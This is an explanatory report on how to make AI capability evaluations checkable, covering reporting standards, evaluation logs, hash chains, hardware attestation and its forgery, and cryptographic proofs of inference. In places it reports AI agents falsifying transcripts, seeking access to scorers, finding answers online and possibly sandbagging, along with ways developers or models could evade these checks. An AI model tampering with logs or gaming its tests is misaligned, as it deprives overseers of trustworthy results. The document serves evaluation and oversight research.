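STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

| Group | What the report should state |
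|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat in question, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how reliable the graders were |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
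| Baseline | How well people did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Many of these items would reveal the choices described above. If a report gives the number of runs, for example, readers can work out how much a developer could have gained by choosing which one to report. STREAM also requires developers to label which model version produced each result. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 did not clearly do this for its two long virology tasks.

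Some details could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard. STREAM lets developers leave these out without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question if readers can still see how hard the question is. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute similarly argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding hazardous data and ways to defeat safeguards.

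Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on the STREAM standard, used it to grade three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Two people independently graded most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. On their best-scoring tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 scored 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5 of 19.

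Together, the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, more than any one met alone, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. None met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that were already among the most open, so these grades probably make the industry in 2025 look better than it was. They are weak evidence about reports from late 2026.

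A high STREAM grade shows only that a report is informative. The test may still be poor and the model dangerous. The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI found that these made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Because STREAM mostly grades the tests that appear in a report, a developer could leave out a test with alarming results and lose few points.

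### Making the choices visible

Preregistration means writing down, before a test, which model and setup the developer will use, how it will combine the runs and what result would change its conclusion. In the earlier example, a developer that had committed to the average of ten runs would have correctly reported a score above 80% about 94% of the time. STREAM asks developers to say whether they registered their criteria publicly or with a credible third party.

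Writing such a plan takes little time, but the developer may later find that the setup it chose is faulty, or that the model has changed. STREAM therefore allows the developer to change its interpretation afterwards if it discloses the change. A developer could evade the rule by running the test ten times as an unofficial pilot and then registering the setup that scored lowest. It could also register a threshold so high that no plausible result would reach it.

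A full list of the tests run would show which results are missing. It might also reveal to competitors and attackers what the developer worries about, and the developer would have to explain every test it abandoned. The developer could reduce these problems by giving the complete list to a government institute and publishing only the total number of tests and the titles that are safe to release. A dishonest developer could still leave off an unwelcome test by calling it debugging, and the list would not include tests the developer never ran for fear of the result.

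Publishing the results of every attempt would let readers calculate the average and the margin of error themselves. ARC Prize did this for the twelve combinations of harness and effort it reported for Astra. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently, without letting developers withdraw it, and to limit how many variants a developer may test at once. In response, Arena instead promised to mark a developer's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Developers have already paid for the computing, so the main drawbacks of publishing for them are embarrassment and less secrecy about unreleased models. LMArena can count the attempts because it runs the test, but a developer that tests on its own machines can stop a run that is going badly and record it as a crash.

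Dated corrections would keep the old score next to the new one, with the reason for the change. Chen wants this kind of explanation to become an industry norm. Writing one takes a few minutes, but a company that corrects itself openly may get worse headlines than one that leaves its mistakes uncorrected. The simplest way to evade this practice is to edit the page without saying so. Forlini could trace OpenAI's changes because the Internet Archive had saved copies of the post and journalists had the draft. Nobody outside the company could have traced changes to a score that existed only in its internal files.

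A developer can also misuse corrections by looking for errors only in the results it dislikes. Each correction may be genuine, but errors in the developer's favour remain, as they did for the tester who reran only the scores above 80%. A useful correction therefore also states which other results the developer checked in the same way.

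## What must be logged so that others can check a result?

Published scores for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to different harnesses, which nobody could work out from the scores alone. To check a result, outsiders must be able to repeat the run, or at least follow how the score came from what the model did. The questions below cover what a record must include to make this possible.

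| What the log records | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, ideally with a hash of the weights | Which model answered? |
| Provider and settings | How did the provider run the model, and how long could it think? |
| Version or hash of the test data | Which questions did the model get? |
| Versions of the harness and scaffold | Which code ran the test, and which tools did the model have? |
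| Limits on time, tokens, memory and cost | When would the harness have stopped the model? |
| Random seeds | Which random choices did the software make? |
| Transcripts | What did the model do? |
| Scorer outputs | Why did each answer pass or fail? |
| Errors and retries | Which runs broke, and did anyone repeat them? |
| Exclusions and manual changes | Who altered or left out what, when and why? |
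| Purpose of the run | Was this a trial or the final test? |

A model's name doesn't always identify it. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, ran into this problem when Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version the day that version came out but kept the old name in its interface (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). A hash of the weights would tell the two versions apart, but only someone who has the weights can compute it, so anyone testing a closed model has to take the developer's word for the hash.

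Two runs of the same benchmark can also use different data. Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, and compared individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, none of the questions matched, although both runs had followed the same procedure. The order of the rows had changed in the data-processing software, so it had picked different examples. On another benchmark, the official record contained only empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. The stored answers revealed this fault, but finding the cause can also require details of how the provider ran the model.

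Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. One program can report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama 2 7B and another 8.79 from the same predictions, because the first averages over word fragments and the second over whole words. When the scorer is a language model, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls for the log to include the scorer's input, its marking instructions and its decision.

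A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices. Recording it lets someone recreate the order of the tasks, for example, but not necessarily the model's answers. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, answers vary even at temperature 0, partly because of how providers batch requests. In its guide, the network also asks evaluators to label every log as a debugging, development or final run.

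### What existing formats record

No single log format is mandatory. The International Network's guide recommends established software such as Inspect or Moonshot but doesn't require a particular format. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats in the results they collected.

Inspect is open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that writes a log for each evaluation it runs. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results, with a public collection of results from many sources, including old papers. The table compares Every Eval Ever with the Inspect fields listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*.

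| | Inspect | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and settings, but no weight hash | Name and developer; provider optional |
| Test data | Name, location and task numbers, but no hash of the dataset | Source of the data; hash of each question optional |
| Code | Saved version of the code, and package versions | Name and version of the evaluation software |
| Limits | Tokens, turns, time and cost, including changes made during the run | Optional |
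| Transcripts | Messages and events for each task | Optional separate file |
| Errors | Errors, retries and invalidated tasks | Optional note for each question |
| Manual changes | Author, time and reason | A new record that replaces the old one |

Inspect also records whether the tester had changed the code without saving a new version. Without this record, two runs could appear to use the same code even though one had a different scorer.

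A reader has to check the entries for individual tasks in an Inspect log, as well as the status at the top. If a test crashes, the tester can rerun the interrupted tasks or record that the operator stopped them. If the tester records them as stopped, the recovered log can have the status "success" even though some tasks never finished, and only the individual entries show which ones.

Here is part of a real record from the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning.

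| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | grok-2-1212 |
| Who ran the test | Arcadia Impact, a third party |
| Type of source | Evaluation run |
| Software | Inspect 0.3.87 |
| Benchmark | GAIA |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Score | 0.03846 |

A score of 1/26 could mean that the model got one of 26 questions right, in which case its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. It could also mean that the model got 10 of 260 right, which would narrow the range to about 2% to 7%. Readers therefore need the number of questions, but on average across the 31 formats, only 30% of records include it. Only 23% include the temperature.

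The gaps are larger when each result counts equally. About 98% of results do not identify the provider that ran the model, largely because most come from research papers, which often omit such details. Every Eval Ever still accepts these results. Requiring the provider's name would exclude nearly its whole collection, but without that requirement, a valid record may lack the details needed to check the result.

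Every Eval Ever does not let anyone edit a record once the project has accepted it. A correction becomes a new record, and the old one stays with a link to its replacement. The main record can also hold a hash of the transcript file, so others can detect if the file is later replaced. The project had not yet dealt with a disputed record when it published these rules.

HAL's harness records model calls, tool calls, settings, token use and cost, grouped by task. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all 21,730 runs. They also found that a setting's name can be uninformative. The software HAL uses to reach different providers converts "high" reasoning effort to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean.

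### What reviewers found in stored transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues searched HAL's logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find specified behaviour in transcripts. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the official answer online in eight cases. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some agents used the wrong credit card to book flights. If only the final answer is scored, an agent that uses the wrong card gets the same zero as one that gives up.

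Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that the official scaffold for TAU-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers, included real test questions among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs by then, and they left that scaffold's results out of their analysis.

Kirgis and colleagues later examined the airline part of TAU-bench with 13 models and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means that on average the models had solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts.

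The corrected score may be somewhat too high. Kirgis and colleagues developed their search by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. But people checked the AI tool's findings on each question, and another team had already found many of the same problems.

The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy when a customer kept pushing for a refund or an upgrade, even though the two models had roughly equal scores.

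### Hash chains

A log is useful as evidence only if people can't secretly change it afterwards. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that when a tester corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. But a tester can also open the log, change the contents directly and save it, and the edit history won't show that change.

A hash chain can reveal whether a log was changed after the run. For each new entry, the harness computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash, so each hash depends on all the entries so far. At the end, the harness sends the last hash to an outsider, such as a government institute.

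Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The log contains the scores of three runs, 62, 81 and 74, and the starting number is 100.

1. For the first entry, 100 × 37 + 62 = 3,762, so the hash is 762.
2. For the second entry, 762 × 37 + 81 = 28,275, so the hash is 275.
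3. For the third entry, 275 × 37 + 74 = 10,249, so the hash is 249. The harness sends 249 to the outsider.

An employee then changes the second score from 81 to 78, to get it under a threshold of 80.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Edited score | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 762 | 62 | 762 |
| 2 | 81 | 275 | 78 | 272 |
| 3 | 74 | 249 | 74 | 138 |

If the employee changes only the score, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 272 instead of the logged 275. If the employee also changes the second hash to 272, the third one no longer matches. The employee can make the log consistent again by recomputing the whole chain, but the final hash is then 138, which doesn't match the outsider's copy, 249.

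With three digits, a patient forger could find other changes that bring the chain back to 249. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

Others could also tell if the third entry were deleted, because the log would end in 275. This also helps detect accidental damage. A damaged log can look like an empty one, and UK AISI changed Inspect in late 2026 to raise an error when this happens.

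The chain protects an entry only after the harness has sent the outsider a hash that covers it. Before then, an employee can change the score and build a consistent chain from the false one. Sending a hash every few minutes leaves less time for this. Sending one at the start of each run also proves that the run took place, even if the developer later deletes the log. The outsider has to store only a few short numbers, which reveal nothing hazardous about the test.

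A hash chain can't detect an entry that was wrong when it was first recorded. If a faulty scorer records 78 when the correct score is 81, every hash will still match, and the auditor will confirm that the score hasn't been altered without learning that it is wrong.

### Keeping the log out of the model's reach

The model under test can also put false entries in the log, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they made transcripts show commands that the machine had not run. A hash chain would have preserved those entries too. The harness therefore has to write the log to a separate machine that the model can't access, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

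Moving the log doesn't help if the information reaching it is already false. A second record made elsewhere can expose the discrepancy. For example, the harness could log the commands the model requested, while the test machine logs the programs that ran. In a hacking test, the model may take over the test machine, so the second record should come from the software that hosts it, which the model can't control unless it breaks out of the virtual machine.

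Existing tools only partly provide this separation. HAL can run each agent on its own virtual machine, but it copies some logs from that machine, and the agent might alter them first. Inspect saves its logs in a local folder by default. UK AISI describes cloud storage as more permanent and secure, but a model that finds the storage password could still change the logs.

### The costs of openness

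Publishing everything would make checking easiest, but a transcript from a hacking or biology test may contain a working attack or dangerous instructions. It also contains the test question and often the answer, which could end up in a later model's training data or web search results. Agents found eight answers during the AssistantBench runs, which shows that the risk of leaked answers is real.

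Developers also want to protect trade secrets, including their models' raw reasoning. That reasoning can be valuable evidence, because a model may write down a plan to cheat before it does anything suspicious. METR's private version of its report on the July incident, written for OpenAI, had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others, and readers have to trust that the paraphrases are fair. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

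Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details from transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. A developer could also publish the settings, scores and hash of each transcript, and show the full transcripts only to the evaluators. The evaluators could then check that the transcripts they received match the published hashes. The public would still depend on the evaluators' judgement of what the transcripts contain.

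Even when transcripts are available, there can be too many for anyone to read in full. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 60 years of full-time work to read them. Some of the text is probably repeated, because agents often resend earlier messages to the model with each new request, but reading even a tenth of the logs would take about six years.

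### How reliable is automated review?

Evaluators therefore use AI models to read transcripts, but those models also need to be checked. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an AI model can be a good reviewer even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also expect a review to cost less than additional test runs.

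METR's experience was less encouraging. It describes the AI agents that did much of its analysis as "often-unreliable". It also merged two categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, because its classifier was so poor at telling them apart. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free model access, ten times the cost of HAL's 21,730 runs. Part of that went on experiments, and the incident was unusually complex, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of a routine review. Review is probably cheap for narrow questions about ordinary transcripts.

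Even a fairly accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18 transcripts with cheating and 49 honest ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. People can read all 67 flagged transcripts, so the false alarms do little harm. Kirgis and colleagues advise testers looking for rare, serious behaviour to focus on missing fewer cases.

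Missed cases are harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged, which can show how many flags are wrong but not how many cases the tool missed. The International Network's guide recommends checking AI reviewers against human labels, as it does for automatic scorers. To measure missed cases, the labelled sample has to include transcripts that the reviewer did not flag. In the example, if people read 150 of the 933 unflagged transcripts at random and find no cheating, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate among the unflagged transcripts is below about 2%. That leaves room for up to 18 missed cases of cheating, the same number that the AI reviewer caught.

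## What can cryptographic attestation prove about an evaluation?

A hash chain shows whether anyone changed a log after the harness wrote it, but not whether the named model produced the entries or whether the stated test ran. Attestation can supply some of that evidence through a signed statement, usually from hardware, of which code and data a computer loaded and what they produced. If an employee later changes the published score, anyone who has the signed statement can see the difference, even if the employee also controls the logs.

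### Protected hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that protects its contents from the machine's operator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that without one, a dishonest operator could read a customer's data during processing, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results.

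The chip keeps the operator from reading the data by encrypting everything the TEE holds in memory. It creates a new encryption key each time the TEE starts and destroys the key when the TEE stops. The chip uses digital signatures to reveal whether the program has been switched. It signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each chip derives its private key from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key.

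An outsider can then check the machine from a distance, a procedure called remote attestation:

1. As the TEE starts, each layer of its software hashes the next layer before handing over control.
2. The outsider sends the TEE a random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
4. The outsider checks the signed report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the last step. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes must match those of software the outsider has approved. The random number must be the one just sent, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report from an honest run.

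A hash doesn't reveal what the software does, so the outsider also needs the source code and a way to rebuild the software bit for bit. If the rebuilt copy has the same hash, the outsider knows that the TEE loaded software built from that source code. Not everyone has to do this, because one person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

Large models run on GPUs, and some recent Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode. According to *C8s* (2026), such a GPU must work with a protected CPU (the computer's main processor), and trust in the whole system starts from the CPU's attestation.

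### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way to run a safety test when the developer won't share its weights, the evaluator won't show the developer its questions, and a third party owns the computer.

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer first has a TEE compress it. That TEE signs the hashes of both versions, as evidence that one came from the other.
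2. A new TEE starts for the test. It creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that covers its software and its public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each verify the attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted test code and questions. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the hashing and signing.
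5. The TEE signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the result, publishes everything in a public registry and shuts down.
6. When someone wants to use the model, another TEE downloads the signed records, loads the model and hashes it. If the hash is wrong, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise it answers the prompt and signs a statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

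The registry contains hashes and scores but no weights or questions, so anyone can read it. A regulator and a customer can look up the same entry, which makes it harder for a developer to show them different results.

The last step would catch a developer that tested one model and served another, but only for users whose prompts go to a TEE. The hash of the weights doesn't cover filters or standing instructions around the model. To cover those, the developer would have to include them in the software that the TEE measures.

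Schnabl and colleagues write that the protocol's signature binds the result to the model and the test, but in their pseudocode it covers only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementation that copied the pseudocode literally would let someone attach a different score to a valid signature.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation could have revealed that Epoch AI had published a result for GPT-5 at the wrong reasoning setting, provided that the signed record included the setting. Like an ordinary hash check, it would not have revealed the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Bicakci, who wants public agencies to use attestation when AI helps them assess grant applications, likewise says that an applicant could verify that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules, but not that the verdict was fair.

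| Open question | What the signed record contains |
|---|---|
| Does the test measure the danger it is meant to measure? | The hash of the test, including any faults |
| Would better prompts or tools have raised the score? | The hash of the prompts and tools that the testers chose |
| Did the model behave as it would in normal use? | The score from this run, even if the model recognised the test or deliberately did badly |
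| Did the developer withhold worse results? | One run, with no list of the others |

The protocol offers limited protection against withheld runs. Each TEE publishes an attestation when it starts, so an attestation without a matching result would show that a test began but its score was never reported. But the operator controls the network connection and could block the attestation. A developer could also run the test on an ordinary computer first and use the TEE only when it expected a good score.

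Attestation may not detect a model that tampers with its own test. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its harness, the hash would no longer match and the TEE would halt at once. That seems too optimistic, because the measurement Bicakci describes covers the code and configuration the TEE started with. An agent that escaped the sandbox and altered the running scorer would leave that measurement unchanged, and the TEE could then sign a false score. OpenAI's agents looked for this kind of access to a scorer in July 2026, so securing the sandbox is as important as signing the results.

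### What the 2025 prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a CPU-only prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversations.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
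|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 CPU cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 CPU cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 CPU cores, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure, that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, leaves out the TEE. It is the ratio of $2.61 for an unprotected CPU to $0.12 for a GPU. With the TEE, the price is $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price. The TEE slowed the CPU by only about 10% but more than doubled the price, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine.

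For testing agents, speed would have been a bigger obstacle than price. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent would take more than six days to write a million tokens, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU.

The scores also show why a compressed copy is a problem. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the original. Some of the gap came from answers the scorer could not read, and leaving those out raises the compressed model's score to 57.4%. Chance contributed too, since the compressed model's score ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three CPU setups. On the toxicity test, the compressed model produced 12 toxic answers out of 500 and the original produced 13. With so few cases, the compressed model's true rate could be between about 1% and 4%, so the test could have missed a substantial change in safety.

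The signature from the preparation step proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If a developer serves the original but attests to the compressed model's score, a gap of a few points could put the compressed model below a danger threshold that the original exceeds. Schnabl and colleagues replied that a protected GPU could run the original, and they expected it to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

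### Attestation on GPUs

The overhead on GPUs was much smaller. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21% to 30% longer for a response, depending on the model.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain why such results differ. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, but standard software could lose 30% to 40%. The GPU calculates as fast with protection as without it, but each instruction sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because the system encrypts the connection. In a simulated model that needed 181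 instructions for each step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one instruction, protection made it take only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure the time needed for attestation.

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured how much time attestation adds to an evaluation, using an H100 and a protected Intel processor. Their system hashes the model, the test data and the final score, then has the chips sign the hashes. Signing took one or two seconds. Hashing and signing together lengthened evaluations by 0.1% to 11%, in addition to the overhead of the trusted execution environment.

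The higher figures come from guarding against an attack in which the operator lets the TEE hash the genuine questions, then swaps them before the model reads them. An operator could do this because large datasets often stay on an ordinary disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each question at the moment the TEE loads it. Software often reads data in random order, so they combine the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order. They also include each question's position number so that nobody can secretly rearrange the file. On MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, this added 11.2% to the running time, compared with 2.5% when the whole test fitted into protected memory.

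When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, protected mode did not work across several GPUs, so a model had to fit on one. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model with 397 billion parameters on eight. Those eight GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte per parameter but not at two. Larger models need several machines. Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder across machines but did not test it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the industry has no common standard for checking attestations from different chips, and that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems.

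### Testing Gemini with secret questions

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test in which hardware protected both a proprietary model close to the frontier and another organisation's private benchmark. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, then five years old, and five sample questions.

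Bucknall and colleagues argued that outside evaluation needs this kind of mutual secrecy. It is hard to achieve because each side has to let the other's program handle its secrets, and each program may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show the other most of its code and redact the rest. Software checks that the redacted parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the TEE. The program runs only after both sides approve it.

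The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI accepted the setup anyway. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, because building it requires a private signing key.

Google also developed the model, owned the data centre and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report, and many of the researchers work there. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking a TEE's guarantees would take collusion between the cloud provider and the chip maker. That reassures a customer with no connection to either, but an evaluator wants protection from the developer, which here was also the cloud provider. The pilot is good evidence that such a test is feasible, but weaker evidence that AVERI could have caught Google cheating.

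### Forged attestations

An operator may not need the chip maker's help. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack on the newest server chips (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device they built for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, which sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic.

Current server chips from Intel and AMD encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign reports for software that had never run in a trusted execution environment. They also passed off a GPU attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI programs with no protection. A developer that extracted a key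 this way could publish a correctly signed score for a test it never ran.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and another from 2025, Battering RAM, to the same repetitive encryption. Fixing it requires new hardware. Intel's older protection for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the design to protect up to a terabyte, which also makes room for large models.

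SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what their TEEs are meant to stop, and expect customers to use a data centre they trust. *TEE Anchor* likewise notes that well-guarded data centres resist such attacks better, because someone has to install the device by hand. Relying on a trusted data centre works well for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, but poorly when the evaluator's main worry is the developer and the developer controls the building. Some TEE users now accept attestations only from chips in known, secure locations. For a safety test, that would mean using a computer controlled by someone with no stake in the score.

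Attacks don't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestations on an older generation of AMD server chips. With that secret, an attacker could forge reports for any version of the chip's firmware. An evaluator can refuse attestations from that generation, but only once it knows about the flaw.

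Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has broken any one type of TEE, and that the chances are independent. The attacker could then forge a result on two types only 0.25% of the time. But both TEEs would hold the weights and questions, so the chance of a leak would rise from 5% to almost 10%. The chances are not really independent either, since Chuang and colleagues' device worked against both Intel and AMD.

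### Proofs that don't rely on a chip

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. A verifier can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the computer that ran the model.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Language models mostly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies the second matrix by them to get (17, 23). Multiplying the first matrix by that gives (63, 143). But multiplying the claimed result by 1 and 2 gives (63, 145), so the claim is false.

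For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If the random numbers come from a large range, a cheat who doesn't know them in advance has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems for language models apply similar random checks to every step of the calculation and use hashes to stop the prover from changing its numbers along the way.

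Producing the proof still takes a lot of computing time. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM produced the first proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model, taking just under 15 minutes for each. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while a lighter method took milliseconds. The lighter method opens only selected paths through the network, so each proof covers a small part of the calculation and reveals some of the weights.

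In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still classed these proofs as a research project that had worked only for small models. Two systems have since worked for much larger ones. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of models with 32 billion parameters. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens. Across different models and lengths, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

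Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. This appears to be the largest model among proofs that state a model size, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek without making its size clear. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 when processing many requests at once. By default, however, each proof checks only one token, the one that follows a 1,024-token passage.

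A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. FlashProve hides the weights in this way, but Sable does not. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, so for now Sable suits open models.

| What the verifier has to trust | TEE | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker and its keys | Yes | No |
| The people with access to the computer | Yes, on current server chips | No |
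| Software | Everything inside the TEE | The proof method and the program that checks it |
| The harness and scorer | Covered if they run inside the TEE | Not covered by Sable or FlashProve |
| That the hash belongs to the model customers get | Yes, unless customers also use a TEE | Yes, unless customers also get proofs |

Both systems also have the problem of the altered copy, because they replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. They do this because a proof needs an exact calculation, and ordinary language models use rounded decimal numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. A developer could remove the discrepancy by giving customers the whole-number version too, if it accepted the loss of accuracy.

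Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds. An agent that spends 300 turns on a single flaw in ExploitBench can easily use more tokens than that, and the proof would not cover the commands that ran on the test machine between turns.

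## When does an independent rerun confirm a result?

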